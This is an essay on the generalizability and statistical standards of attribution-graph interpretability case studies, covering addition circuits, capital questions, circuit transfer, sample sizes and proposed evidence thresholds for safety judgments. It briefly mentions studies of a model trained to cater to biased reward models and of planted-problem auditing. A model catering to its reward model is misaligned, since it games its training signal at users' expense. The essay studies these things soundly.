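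Model size is the favored explanation for the mixed results, and the "a" and "an" experiments support it within one family. But Haiku also differs from the open models in its training and in the transcoder used to study it, and the two models with 8 and 9 billion parameters differed from each other. The poem study showed that Haiku can plan a rhyme, but not that language models generally do, and the later work suggests that small ones usually don't.

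### Addition, where researchers could check every case

Most mechanisms apply to an open-ended set of prompts, but for two-digit addition it is possible to test every prompt. Anthropic's researchers ran Haiku on all 10,000 prompts of the form "calc: a+b=", with a and b each from 0 to 99, and plotted when each feature was active. The plots show a feature's activity on every prompt in this set, so the researchers no longer had to guess its role from text examples.

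The model computes 36 + 59 along two paths, each with a middle step. On the rough-size path, features for the approximate size of each number activate a feature for adding something near 36 to something near 60, which activates a feature for sums near 92. On the last-digit path, features for the two last digits activate a feature for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9, which activates a feature for sums ending in 5. The researchers call the middle features lookup-table features because each stores a small piece of an addition table.

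A short argument explains why such a middle step has to exist. A feature's total input is a sum, so each of the two numbers contributes separately. Write $g(a)$ for the contribution of the first number and $h(b)$ for that of the second. Then

$$[g(1)+h(4)] + [g(2)+h(3)] = [g(1)+h(3)] + [g(2)+h(4)]$$

Suppose a feature adds one input from each number and is active when the total exceeds a threshold. If it were active for both 1 + 4 and 2 + 3, it would also be active for 1 + 3 or 2 + 4, because the totals for the first pair of sums add up to the same amount as the totals for the second pair. Neither 1 + 3 nor 2 + 4 equals 5, so no such feature can detect "the sum is 5" directly from the two numbers. This conclusion doesn't depend on a sample of prompts, which makes it more secure than most general claims from case studies. It doesn't show which intermediate features a model uses.

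The weights between features gave further evidence, because the part of a connection that runs within one token position has the same weight on every prompt, and only the activation that multiplies it changes. In their 18-layer model, the researchers examined 2,931 features that were prominent in addition and could interpret most of the connections. For instance, features for sums ending in 5 received input from features for both "6 + 9" and "7 + 8". Interpreting weights this way works badly outside a narrow domain, because millions of features share the residual stream and many pairs have large weights even though they are never active together.

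The full check also exposed the mislabeled "6 + 9" feature, which is easy to mistake for a "sum ends in 5" feature in text examples because a 5 follows in both cases. The researchers had trouble telling apart features that estimate size at different scales, and some features looked selective only because certain numbers were common in the example texts. The researchers expect labeling to be much harder for behaviors like refusal, which has many gradations that no one can list in full.

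Lindsey and colleagues then looked for the "6 + 9" feature outside arithmetic prompts. It was active in tables of astronomical measurements, where the model had to predict the end of an observation period, in a spreadsheet whose costs rose by a fixed amount, and in academic citations. Volume 36 of the journal *Polymer* appeared in 1995, and the model can get the year by adding 36 to 1959, the year before the journal's founding. The graph for the citation prompt contained five features recognizable from the graphs for simple addition. When the researchers replaced the "6 + 9" feature with "9 + 9", the predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998.

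This is the best case for reuse of a mechanism, because the feature, the step and the effect all carried over to a very different text. Its scope is still limited. The 10,000 prompts show when each feature is active, but the researchers did not build and test a graph for each one.

### Two-step questions about a hundred places

Automated labeling lets researchers look for the same step in many graphs. *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* used 100 questions like the Dallas one, 50 with a U.S. state as the intermediate step and 50 with a country, on Gemma-2-2B with per-layer transcoders. A language model described each feature from text examples and the tokens the feature promotes or suppresses, then grouped the descriptions into supernodes. It produced a supernode for the state or country in 97 of the 100 graphs. The researchers checked the other three by hand. Two contained suitable features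 that the software had missed, and the third had none after pruning.

They also found that setting these supernodes to zero reduced the probability of the correct answer and doubling them increased it. These changes are much milder than the negative multiples used in the Dallas study. The effect held whether or not Gemma had answered the prompt correctly. The intermediate step can therefore be present, and affect the probability of the correct answer, even on a prompt that the model gets wrong.

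The 97 percent figure measures how often a supernode for the right place turned up. The language model that grouped the features could see the question and Gemma's three most likely answers, which made such a supernode more likely. It could infer "Texas" from "Dallas" and "Austin" alone. A control with shuffled feature descriptions would measure this bias.

Redirecting the answer is a harder test than raising or lowering its probability. Birardi and Paulo swapped one state for another, also in Gemma-2-2B, and succeeded for 31 to 73 percent of pairs, depending on how they chose the settings. The two studies used different transcoders and different questions, so the figures aren't strictly comparable. Still, they suggest that the step from city to state occurs on nearly all questions of this kind, but that researchers can control the answer through it much less reliably.

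### Small changes to a task

The capital questions all share the same task and nearly the same wording. In *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) examined what happens when the wording, difficulty or subject changes but the task stays the same. They studied circuits of attention heads and MLP layers, not transcoder features, in GPT-2 small, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B.

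They wrote 32 variants of four tasks. In entity binding, for example, a prompt lists which object is in which box and then asks about one box. For each variant, they found a circuit on 600 prompts and tested it on 200 others. They measured faithfulness as

$$f(C) = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(G) - m(\varnothing)}$$

where $m$ is the gap between the scores of the right answer and a wrong one, $G$ is the full model, $C$ is the circuit, and $\varnothing$ is the model with every component disrupted. A score of 1 means that the circuit does as well as the full model, and 0 means that it does no better than the disrupted one.

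They then tested each circuit on variants of the same task. They counted a circuit as failing to transfer if it scored worse than the variant's own circuit by more than the noise in the test.

| Task | Pairs of variants | Both circuits transfer | Only one transfers | Neither transfers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object identification | 21 | 3 | 14 | 4 |
| Entity binding | 101 | 28 | 70 | 3 |
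| Addition | 5 | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Completing a repeated sequence | 9 | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 136 | 43 | 86 | 7 |

Fewer than a third of the pairs transferred both ways, but about three quarters of the pairs came from entity binding, so the total mostly reflects that task. Among the other 35 pairs, 15 transferred both ways. The count also doesn't distinguish small losses above the noise from very large ones. In one very large loss, Qwen's circuit for questions about the first object in the list scored 0.93 on those questions but 0.27 on questions about the eighth, although only the position of the answer had changed.

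Transfer in one direction was the most common outcome. This could happen if one variant needs everything the other needs and something more, or if two different mechanisms share some parts. The overlap between circuits was a weak predictor of which pairs transferred. On a scale where 1 means identical connections, the median overlap was 0.54 for pairs that transferred both ways, 0.55 for pairs that transferred one way, and 0.45 for pairs that failed in both directions.

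Rai and colleagues also showed that adding prompts can hide the problem. They mixed addition and entity-binding prompts in equal numbers and searched for one circuit in Llama. The circuit scored 0.92 on addition, the same as the addition-only circuit, and 0.70 on entity binding, slightly better than the entity-binding circuit's 0.60. But the separate circuits failed on each other's task, with scores of −0.17 and 0.12. The combined circuit therefore contained two mechanisms, which its high score did not reveal. They suggest grouping prompts by their attribution patterns before looking for circuits, and they treat the groups as hypotheses.

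A single-prompt graph can't merge the mechanisms of different prompts like this, but it also can't show which group its prompt belongs to. A researcher who traces a question about the first box can't tell from the graph that the model uses a different mechanism for the eighth box.

Another approach is to count how often a mechanism recurs. In *Skill Path*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) built many circuits in GPT-2 small for simple skills, such as continuing a repeated pattern. They scored each path by the share of samples in which it appeared for the original text but not for two altered versions that lacked the skill. Removing the most frequent paths changed the answer on almost all of 500 test samples, while removing 500 random paths had much less effect. This comes closer to measuring prevalence than anything in the original case studies, but the skills are much simpler than planning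 or diagnosis.

### Graphs for a concept instead of a word

Most attribution graphs explain one output token, so they vary between prompts partly because the token being predicted differs. In *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?*, Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) trained probes to detect toxicity, sentiment, reasoning and truthfulness in the activations of Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B, then built graphs that explain a probe's score on each prompt instead of an output token. The graphs differed between prompts at the periphery but shared a core of features that became active early and persisted through the layers.

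Part of this shared core may come from the method. Every graph for toxicity traces back from the same probe direction, so features that write strongly in that direction tend to appear in all of them. The researchers' ablation tests give better evidence that the features matter. On toxicity prompts in Gemma, removing the features found only in the probe's graph cut the average score from 102.5 to 41.3 and never changed the next token. Removing features found only in the ordinary graph for the next token changed the token every time and left the toxicity score almost the same. The separation was weaker for truthfulness. Removing the probe's features changed the token in a quarter of cases in Gemma and had almost no effect on the score in Llama.

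The part of a mechanism that recurs across prompts can explain how a model recognizes something without explaining its output. If researchers found the same toxicity features on every harmful request, they would still have to test whether those features cause the refusals.

### What kinds of behavior these tests cover

The evidence that mechanisms generalize is strongest for short questions that share a template and have an easily named intermediate step, such as a state, a country or a sum of two digits. On these questions, the same steps recur on most prompts, and interventions usually have effects in the expected direction. But a mechanism can fail to hold after changes that look minor to a person, such as asking about the eighth object instead of the first, needing "a" instead of "an", or moving to a smaller model. A researcher therefore can't tell from the wording of two prompts whether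 the model handles them the same way.

Almost all of the multi-prompt work uses open models with 14 billion parameters or fewer, and many of the results come from Gemma-2-2B alone. The tasks are mostly recall, arithmetic, grammar and copying, with the couplets and programming problems as the main exceptions. Researchers already expected to find a clear mechanism for these tasks. No comparable work across many prompts has followed up the case studies that matter most for safety, such as those on refusals, invented facts and a model that caters to its reward model. More prompts are also harder to write for these, because it is less clear what counts as another example of the same behavior.

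*LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* also includes a small experiment that goes beyond prepared tasks. The researchers built graphs for 1,000 Wikipedia snippets, had a language model rate how interesting each one was, and read the top ten themselves. They found two worth reporting. In one, Gemma-2-2B continues "the highway begins to follow the North" with "Fork", and the graph contains many features for rivers, although the text never mentions water. Further sampling gave "Fork of the Flathead River", so the model may already have been planning to name a river. To confirm that, researchers would have to suppress the river features and check whether the model names something other than a river.

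## How many prompts are enough?

The number of prompts needed ranges from one to more than several hundred, depending on what researchers claim about a model and how they choose the prompts.

A single case refutes the claim that a model never does something, even if researchers picked the prompt by hand. Claims about how common a mechanism is require random prompts. If researchers define a population of prompts, draw one at random, and find the mechanism, they can say with 95 percent confidence that its prevalence is at least 5 percent, because a lower prevalence would have produced this result less than 5 percent of the time. If they picked the prompt because it showed the mechanism, they could have found such a prompt at almost any prevalence, so the case shows only that prevalence is above zero.

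### Formulas for random prompts

If all $n$ random prompts show the mechanism, the 95 percent lower bound on its prevalence is

$$p_{\text{low}} = 0.05^{1/n}$$

Five successes out of five give a lower bound of 55 percent on the success rate, and ten out of ten give 74 percent. Researchers can use the same formula to find how many prompts they need to bound the failure rate. If a mechanism fails on 5 percent of prompts, the probability that it succeeds on all $n$ random prompts is $0.95^n$, which first drops below 5 percent at $n = 59$.

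To estimate a prevalence $p$ within a margin $m$, researchers need about

$$n = \frac{1.96^2\, p(1-p)}{m^2}$$

prompts. The product $p(1-p)$ is largest at $p = 0.5$, so planning for that value is safe when nobody knows the prevalence. Halving the margin takes four times as many prompts.

| Claim, at 95% confidence | Random prompts | Result needed |
|---|---|---|
| Prevalence is at least 5% | 1 | a success |
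| Prevalence is above half | 5 | no failures |
| Prevalence is at least 90% | 29 | no failures |
| The failure rate is below 5% | 59 | no failures |
| The failure rate is below 5% | 93 | at most one failure |
| The failure rate is below 1% | 299 | no failures |
| Prevalence is known within 10 points | 97 | any |
| Prevalence is known within 5 points | 385 | any |

Researchers have to choose the sample size and the number of failures they will allow before they start. If they plan for 59 prompts with no failures, but extend the sample to 93 after seeing one, a mechanism with a true failure rate of 5 percent passes 7.5 percent of the time instead of just under 5.

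The margin formula works badly near 0 and 100 percent. The automated annotation study that found a supernode for the right state or country in 97 of 100 graphs would get an interval of 93.7 to 100.3 percent. The Wilson interval avoids impossible values:

$$\frac{\hat p + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{n}}$$

With $\hat p = 0.97$, $n = 100$ and $z = 1.96$, the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 91.5 to 99 percent. It covers only how often the software recovered a supernode. Estimating how often Gemma used the supernode to reach its answer would require a separate count and interval from the steering results.

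The interval is much wider for smaller samples. Lindsey and colleagues redirected the ending of a couplet in 70 percent of cases, using 25 random poems. If each poem counts as one case, the Wilson interval runs from 50 to 84 percent.

### Defining the population

These figures describe the population from which researchers drew the prompts. The same mechanism could be more or less common among questions about the capital of the state containing a city, among two-step questions, and among questions in general.

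Researchers need to define the population of prompts before they see any results, because otherwise they can exclude failures by redefining it. If a mechanism appears on 80 of 100 prompts and the researchers then decide that 15 of the failures weren't two-step questions, the rate rises from 80 to 94 percent.

A sampling frame, the list or rule from which researchers draw their prompts, can be narrower than it looks. *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* used 1,000 Wikipedia prompts, but kept only positions where Gemma-2-2B's top prediction was the actual next word and had a probability of at most 80 percent. It also excluded common function words and fragments as targets, and took at most five prompts from any article. Only a few percent of the candidates remained. These rules make sense for finding interesting graphs, but a prevalence measured on these prompts would not apply to Wikipedia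 text in general, and certainly not to conversations.

The same paper's 100 capital questions all use one template, "The capital of the {state/country} containing {city} is". Half of them cover every U.S. state once, so the choice of states adds no sampling error. Results could still differ with other cities or wordings, and the 91.5 to 99 percent interval can't account for variation in wording because the study tried only one.

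### Why 100 prompts can be worth 18

Prompts from the same template tend to succeed or fail together, so each new one adds less information than an independent prompt would. Statisticians call such groups clusters. With clusters of equal size $m$, the design effect is

$$\text{DEFF} = 1 + (m-1)\rho, \qquad n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{\text{DEFF}}$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation between results in the same cluster and $n_{\text{eff}}$ is the number of independent prompts that would give the same precision. Suppose researchers write ten templates and fill each one ten times, and $\rho$ is 0.5. The design effect is 5.5, so the 100 prompts are worth about 18, and the margin is 23 points instead of 10. With the same $\rho$, 100 fillings of a single template would be worth about two prompts. In practice nobody could even estimate $\rho$ from one template, because that takes a comparison between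 templates.

Clustering can have a large effect in language model evaluations. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats test questions as draws from a larger population and accounts for correlations within each cluster when calculating the standard error of the average score. On MGSM, which has 250 math problems, each in ten languages, the clustered standard error was 1.88 times the naive one. Squaring this ratio gives a design effect of about 3.5, so the 2,500 questions provide about as much precision as 700 independent ones. On a reading test with several questions per passage, the ratio was 3.05 and the design effect about 9.

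Paraphrases of the same question also form a cluster. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) therefore resamples whole questions instead of individual paraphrases to estimate uncertainty. It cites a finding that standard errors in typical evaluation pipelines are 40 to 60 percent too small. If a reported standard error is half the true value, the effective sample size is a quarter of the apparent one.

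Attribution-graph studies have the same problem on a smaller scale. The automated annotation study compared its supernodes with human ones on 15 reference graphs. Three of the prompts ask about Michael Jordan's sport in different languages, three are analogies that begin with Mexico, and others come in pairs, such as "The girl that the teacher sees" and "The girls that the teacher sees". Grouped this way, the prompts form only eight families.

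### Separate groups and held-out prompts

When a mechanism may depend on the kind of prompt, researchers can divide the population into groups, called strata, and sample each one separately. If group $h$ makes up a share $W_h$ of the population, the overall estimate is

$$\hat p = \sum_h W_h\, \hat p_h$$

Suppose a mechanism operates on 90 percent of questions about the first four objects in a list and 20 percent of questions about the last four, and the two groups are equally common. The overall prevalence is 55 percent, which describes neither group. With 100 prompts drawn at random from all the questions, the margin of error is 9.8 points. With 50 prompts from each group, it falls to 6.9 points because the split between groups no longer varies by chance. Researchers also see the two separate rates, which they need more than the average. However, a margin of 10 points within every group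 can require 97 prompts per group, so treating eight list positions as separate groups could require 776.

The sample sizes above apply to held-out prompts, meaning prompts not used to choose the labels, groupings, intervention layer or strength. If researchers tune these on 60 prompts and report the success rate on the same 60, the rate is too high by an unknown amount. They should hold out whole templates, since a new city in a familiar template tests very little.

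### How many prompts an intervention needs

Estimating how much an intervention changes the output is a different problem from counting how often a mechanism appears. Researchers should compare each prompt with itself, with and without the intervention, or with the labeled features and with random ones. Some prompts are easier than others, and a paired comparison removes that variation. If both conditions have variance $\sigma^2$ across prompts and their scores have correlation $r$, the variance of the difference falls from $2\sigma^2$ to

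$$2\sigma^2(1-r)$$

At a correlation of 0.5, pairing halves the variance and therefore the number of prompts needed. (Miller's worked example gives a saving of a third, but the formula in his paper gives a half.)

To have an 80 percent chance of detecting an average effect $\delta$ at the 5 percent significance level, researchers need about

$$n = 7.85 \left(\frac{\sigma_d}{\delta}\right)^2$$

independent prompts, where $\sigma_d$ is the standard deviation of the paired differences. Suppose that removing a supernode lowers the probability of the right answer by 20 points on average, with a standard deviation of 40 points. About 32 prompts are enough. An average effect of 5 points with the same spread would take about 503. Many evaluations fall short by this standard. *evalci* (2026), which introduces a software library for analyzing them, cites evidence that many standard language test sets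 are too small to detect the effects that papers claim.

For a binary outcome, such as whether a swap produces the predicted capital, only prompts on which the labeled and random features give different results are informative. If the labeled features succeed and the random ones fail on six prompts, and the reverse never happens, the two-sided p-value is $2 \times 0.5^6 \approx 0.03$. With five such prompts it is 0.06.

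An average can also hide prompts on which the effect is reversed, as it did with the steering vectors on gun-rights questions. Researchers should plot the effect on every prompt and report the share with the opposite sign. If none of 59 randomly sampled prompts shows a reversal, they can say with 95 percent confidence that fewer than 5 percent of the prompts in the population they sampled from would show one.

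#### Testing many features

Testing many features on the same prompts produces false discoveries. If none of the 55 nodes in a default pruned graph matters, testing each at a 5 percent threshold will still produce almost three false positives on average. If the tests are independent, the chance of at least one is about 94 percent.

The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, which gives 0.0009 here. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is less strict. It limits the expected share of false discoveries among the features that pass by sorting the p-values from smallest to largest and raising the threshold with rank. If 20 of the 55 features pass, the threshold for the 20th is about 0.018. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* names both as remedies for the kind of error behind the salmon result.

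In the example that needed 32 prompts, Bonferroni correction raises the number to about 70 for 55 features and about 96 for 1,000, so the number of prompts grows much more slowly than the number of tests. Null controls need a larger increase. To get a p-value as low as about 0.0009 from random feature sets, researchers have to run at least 1,099 sets per supernode, compared with 19 for a single test at 5 percent.

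### How much circuits vary between samples

Researchers have measured variation across prompts for circuits of attention heads and MLP layers, but not yet for attribution graphs. In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025) calculated the exact effect of each connection in GPT-2 small on individual inputs. The standard deviation across inputs was often about half the average effect. If the effects follow a bell curve, an effect measured on a single prompt could lie anywhere from near zero to twice the average. Estimating the average to within 10 percent would take about 97 prompts.

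Exact effects are slow to calculate, so most circuit discovery uses approximations such as edge attribution patching (EAP), which estimates effects from gradients. With EAP, the standard deviation often exceeded the average effect, which raises the number of prompts needed from 97 to at least 385. Attribution graphs avoid this approximation noise because their edge weights are exact for the local replacement model. The weights still vary between prompts, though, and the transcoder adds errors.

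Méloux and colleagues then measured how much this variation changes the final circuit. They ran EAP-IG, a more accurate relative of EAP, on GPT-2 small and two 1-billion-parameter Llama models. They made 100 bootstrap datasets, each the same size as the original and drawn from its prompts with repeats allowed, and reran the whole discovery procedure on each. They compared the resulting circuits with the Jaccard index, the number of connections two circuits share divided by the number that appear in either.

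| Change to the prompts | Average Jaccard index | Average share of inputs on which circuit and model disagree |
|---|---|---|
| Bootstrap resampling | 0.56 | 44% |
| New prompts from a related set | 0.79 | 30% |
| Paraphrasing | 0.80 | 15% |

Two circuits of 100 connections each share about 72 of them if their index is 0.56. Circuits were less stable in the Llama models than in GPT-2 small. Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if the index averages above 0.8 over at least 100 resamples, or about 89 shared connections out of 100. The index gives every connection equal weight, so a circuit could have a stable core and still score poorly because its weakest connections change from one resample to the next.

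Small samples can also make a circuit look better than it is. Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, tested six published circuits. One test asks whether the circuit and the full model are equally likely to outperform each other on a random input. The circuit passes if the data don't contradict this, which is more likely when the sample is small. The two circuits that researchers had built into a model by hand passed, and the four discovered in trained models failed.

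But a test that passes a circuit unless it finds a significant difference from the model is easier to pass with fewer prompts. If the model beats the circuit on 8 of 10 prompts, an ordinary test of equal chances gives a p-value of 0.11, so the circuit passes. If the model wins on 40 of 50 prompts, the same 80 percent rate, the circuit clearly fails. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that they did not study how often their tests miss real differences. Researchers can avoid the problem by setting the largest acceptable difference in advance and requiring the whole confidence interval for the difference to fall within that limit.

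The test for unnecessary connections uses a Bonferroni correction because it examines many connections at once. The circuits for indirect object identification and for completing a year range both failed the test. Researchers could remove about 20 percent of the connections from the first and about half from the second without making either much less faithful to the model.

### What more prompts cannot fix

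Larger samples reduce only the error that comes from the choice of prompts. In a preregistered study, *Explanation Multiplicity*, Mahale (2026) ran circuit discovery on GPT-2 small's indirect object identification task with 15,840 combinations of settings from published software. Of these combinations, 7,561 produced a circuit, and fixed rules turned each circuit into a short statement about where in the model the behavior occurs and how many components it involves. Two randomly chosen combinations gave different statements 73.2 percent of the time. The most common statement placed the behavior in early layers (41.1 percent), and the next most common in late layers (28.5 percent).

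Holding the evaluation metric fixed lowered the disagreement to 59.4 percent. Holding fixed the random seed, which determines the sampled prompts, lowered it by only 0.1 points. Standardizing the prompts alone would therefore have fixed very little, although the prompts could still matter, because the other settings varied in that comparison. The study covers one small model and one task, and more than half of the combinations produced no circuit, mostly under three of the four metrics. When Mahale ignored circuit size in the statements and compared only circuits of equal size, 27 percent of pairs still disagreed.

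For a prevalence estimate, the two sources of error combine as

$$\text{SE}^2 = \tau^2 + \frac{p(1-p)}{n}$$

where SE is the total standard error and $\tau$ is the standard deviation between equally reasonable analyses. If $\tau$ is 10 points and $p$ is 0.5, the total is 11.2 points with 97 prompts and 10.3 points with 385. Almost 300 more prompts would improve the estimate by less than a point, so the effort would be better spent on a second transcoder or a second person grouping the features.

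### The cost of reading graphs

Lindsey and colleagues write that the overall picture in a graph is usually clear within one to two hours, and that validation can take longer. Automated annotation costs about $0.05 for a graph pruned to 40 to 80 features and about $0.60 for one with around 585 features.

| Graphs | Reading by hand | Automated annotation |
|---|---|---|
| 59 | 59 to 118 hours | $3 to $35 |
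| 97 | 97 to 194 hours | $5 to $58 |
| 385 | 385 to 770 hours | $19 to $231 |

The difficulty goes beyond the hours required, because Anthropic's graphs gave satisfying insight on only about a quarter of the prompts tried. Suppose researchers trace 97 random prompts, can read 24 of the graphs and find the mechanism in all 24. The mechanism may or may not be present in the other 73, so its prevalence could be anywhere from 25 to 100 percent, even before accounting for sampling error. Tracing more prompts until 97 graphs are readable doesn't solve this, since prompts with readable graphs may differ from the rest in their mechanisms.

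Automation makes it practical to interpret hundreds of graphs but introduces errors. On the 15 reference graphs, a language model was given a supernode's description and asked which of ten candidate features belonged to it. It chose correctly 81 percent of the time when software had grouped the 50 most influential features, and 67 percent of the time when people had made the supernodes. This test shows that the descriptions match the features, but not that the graph explains the model's behavior correctly. The software ignores each feature's layer and position and the connections between features, and its labels on arithmetic prompts were too coarse to show the known steps. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* groups features by rules instead, which is easier to check because every grouping follows from a threshold that a researcher can inspect and change.

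Researchers can combine the two approaches by annotating every graph automatically and reading a random subset by hand to estimate the software's error rates. If the software reports a mechanism on a share $q$ of prompts, finds it on a share $s$ of the prompts where it is present, and reports it on a share $f$ of those where it is absent, the true prevalence is

$$p = \frac{q - f}{s - f}$$

With invented values of $q = 0.40$, $s = 0.90$ and $f = 0.30$, the true prevalence is 17 percent, less than half of the 40 percent the software reports. The accuracy of this correction depends on the hand-read subset. If that subset contains 30 prompts without the mechanism, the estimate of $f$ has a margin of error of about 16 percentage points, and the corrected prevalence could be anywhere from 0 to 34 percent, even if $s$ were known exactly.

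## What should be required for each use of a case study?

A researcher who wants an idea for the next experiment can afford to be wrong, because the experiment will expose the mistake. A company that wrongly judges a model safe may find out only after the model does harm. The evidence a case study needs therefore depends on what people will do with it. There are four main uses, from the least demanding to the most:

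- Suggesting a hypothesis. A short vignette by Isaac Kauvar on the Transformer Circuits Thread, the site where Anthropic's interpretability team publishes, studies one graph of Claude 3.5 Haiku answering in the role of a preschool student. Kauvar offers it as a first attempt.
- Explaining one output, as the Dallas study does.
- Describing a general behavior, such as "the model plans its rhymes".
- Supporting a safety judgment. In its risk report for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic argues that the risk of the model's own actions contributing to a later catastrophe is "very low but not negligible". A case study could be part of the evidence for such a judgment.

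No published source sets numbers for all four, so the thresholds in this table are a proposal.

| Use | Prompts | Interventions | Controls | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suggest a hypothesis | One, chosen in any way | None | None | Report the scores, with no minimum |
| Explain one output | The prompt in question and one close variant | A swap with a predicted new answer, plus plain removal, at a layer and strengths fixed in advance | 20 matched random feature sets and a graph from the other kind of transcoder | Replacement score of at least 0.5 |
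| Describe a general behavior | 97 random prompts from a defined population, spread over many templates | One fixed test, run on every prompt | The same random sets on every prompt, and shuffled labels | A clear result on at least 80% of prompts |
| Support a judgment that a model is safe | As above, plus 29 test models with planted problems | As above | Test models without a problem, and analysts who don't know which are which | At least 90% of planted problems found |

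A hypothesis needs no minimum because later experiments will test it. The danger is that people start to cite it as a finding.

An explanation of one output needs only the prompt it explains, but comparing it with a close variant, such as a prompt about Michael Batkin instead of Michael Jordan, helps reveal features that matter because they are inactive. Swapping in the variant's features has to produce a specific new answer, since intervening on random features often removes the old one. Testing plain removal as well guards against intervention strengths that make a minor feature look necessary. Twenty random feature sets are enough for a p-value below 0.05 if the chosen features have a larger effect than all of them, and a graph built with another transcoder guards against skipped steps. If the replacement score is below 0.5, most of the influence on the answer starts in error nodes, so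 computation that the graph doesn't explain may have determined the answer.

For a general behavior, 97 independent prompts give a margin of error of 10 percentage points. If a fifth of the prompts give no clear result, they add another 20 points of uncertainty about prevalence, about the width of the sampling interval. Anthropic's graphs gave satisfying insight on only about a quarter of prompts, so reading graphs can't currently meet this requirement. Researchers can instead use a few graphs to design a test that doesn't require reading them, such as a swap, and run it on every prompt. Controls with 20 random sets for each of the 97 prompts take 1,940 runs, less than a twentieth of the number of swaps that Birardi and Paulo ran.

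The safety requirements apply only when a case study is used to argue that a model is safe. A case study that reveals a dangerous mechanism only has to meet the standard for explaining one output, because one confirmed case is enough to show that the mechanism exists.

### What published standards would reject

Under the standard that Lindsey and colleagues apply, a graph fails if its predicted effects don't appear when researchers intervene on the original model. It passes if the effects go in the right direction at an intervention strength the researchers picked, even if no one checks whether unrelated features would have the same effects.

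*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* treats an explanation as a statistical estimate. Researchers first state three things: the questions the explanation should answer, the kinds of explanation they will consider, and how they measure error. They then report the average error,

$$L(e) = \mathbb{E}_{q}\left[D\big(\text{true answer to } q,\ \text{answer given by } e\big)\right]$$

where $e$ is the explanation, $q$ is a question such as "what happens to the output if this feature is set to zero?", and $D$ is the error measure. They also report the uncertainty, the results of null controls, the scope of the claim, and any rival explanation that fits equally well. This standard rejects a striking swap that has no null control. It doesn't stop researchers from choosing questions that favor their explanation, but it makes them disclose the choice.

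The strictest conditions come from Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*. Their company, Guide Labs, builds models designed to be interpretable, so it has a stake in the argument that explaining ordinary models after training is unreliable. They call an explanation faithful if it meets two conditions:

- Agreement. The explanation predicts the size of an intervention's effect before anyone runs it. If $\Delta \ell$ is the measured change in a token's score and $\hat{\Delta} \ell$ the predicted one, then $|\Delta \ell - \hat{\Delta} \ell| \le \xi$, where $\xi$ is a tolerance stated in advance.
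- Validity. The intervention puts the model only in states that its training prepared it for. For internal variables, this means staying within the range of values that occur normally.

The Dallas swaps don't meet the validity requirement, because their negative values and strong injections are outside the normal range. They don't meet the agreement requirement either, because the researchers predicted which answer would appear but not how much its score would change.

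Three invented results show how the standards differ:

| Result | Anthropic's interventions | Statistical view | Agreement and validity |
|---|---|---|---|
| A swap gives the predicted answer at eight times normal strength, with no random controls | accepts | rejects | rejects |
| Removing a supernode changes the score by the predicted amount, but removing random features changes it as much | accepts | rejects | accepts |
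| Removing a supernode has a larger effect than removing any of 20 random sets, but half the predicted size | accepts | accepts, with the error reported | rejects |

The proposed table draws on all three. It requires plain removal alongside any stronger intervention, but it doesn't require interventions to stay within the normal range, because transcoder features probably capture only part of a mechanism, in which case gentle interventions would miss real mechanisms.

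Madsen and colleagues add a coverage condition for models they call inherently interpretable. The named concepts must account for at least a stated fraction of the prediction, and researchers must report the rest. Their definition sets no number for that fraction or for the tolerance. Their own model, Steerling-8B, has a layer of named concepts just before the output, and each token's score is the sum of the concepts' contributions and a remainder:

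$$\ell_y = \sum_c \phi_c(y) + \rho(y)$$

Here $\phi_c(y)$ is the contribution of concept $c$ to the score of token $y$, and $\rho(y)$ is the unexplained remainder. Agreement is exact for this layer, because changing a concept changes the score by exactly its contribution. But this guarantee covers only the last step, not how the rest of the network arrived at a concept, which the Dallas study tried to find out. Madsen and colleagues say they don't claim the whole model is understandable, and they warn that a concept's contribution can be correct even if its label is incomplete, for example when a "sports" concept also encodes gender.

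#### Earlier standards

Causal scrubbing, which Redwood Research proposed in 2022, tests a hypothesis about a mechanism by replacing the activations of one part of the model with activations from another input that the hypothesis treats as equivalent for that part. If the hypothesis is right, the model's behavior should stay the same. In the Dallas study, researchers could replace the "Texas" activations with those from a prompt about Houston, and the model should still answer "Austin". This test complements a swap, which checks that the answer changes when it should. A later post discusses the pitfalls of causal scrubbing.

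A related metric, interchange-intervention accuracy, measures how often replacing an activation with one from another input gives the output that the proposed algorithm predicts. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* shows that this accuracy equals one minus the average error $L(e)$ for a particular choice of questions and error measure, and notes that researchers usually report it without an uncertainty estimate.

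Another approach is to use shared benchmarks, which test every method on the same models, including some whose mechanisms are known because researchers built them in. Geng and colleagues later used one such benchmark, InterpBench, in their study of misranked circuits. A benchmark can show that a method often fails where the answer is known, but it can't confirm a particular claim about Claude 3.5 Haiku.

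### The case against strict standards now

Lindsey and colleagues call interpretability "a pre-paradigmatic field still in search of the right abstractions", so they compare their work with descriptive biology. They don't expect cross-layer transcoders to be the best long-term way to understand models and think they will probably publish significantly different methods. If they do, running hundreds of prompts to measure how common a mechanism is could waste effort, because the features that define it may not exist in the next method. Strict standards could also push researchers toward simple recall and arithmetic, where tests are easy to write, and discourage them from publishing puzzling cases.

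Researchers studying a model trained to please biased reward models were surprised to find that its features for reward-model biases were active in every chat, whatever the topic. If they had planned only to test the prediction that these features respond to topics such as recipes and poems, they could have confirmed it and missed the more important fact that the features were always active.

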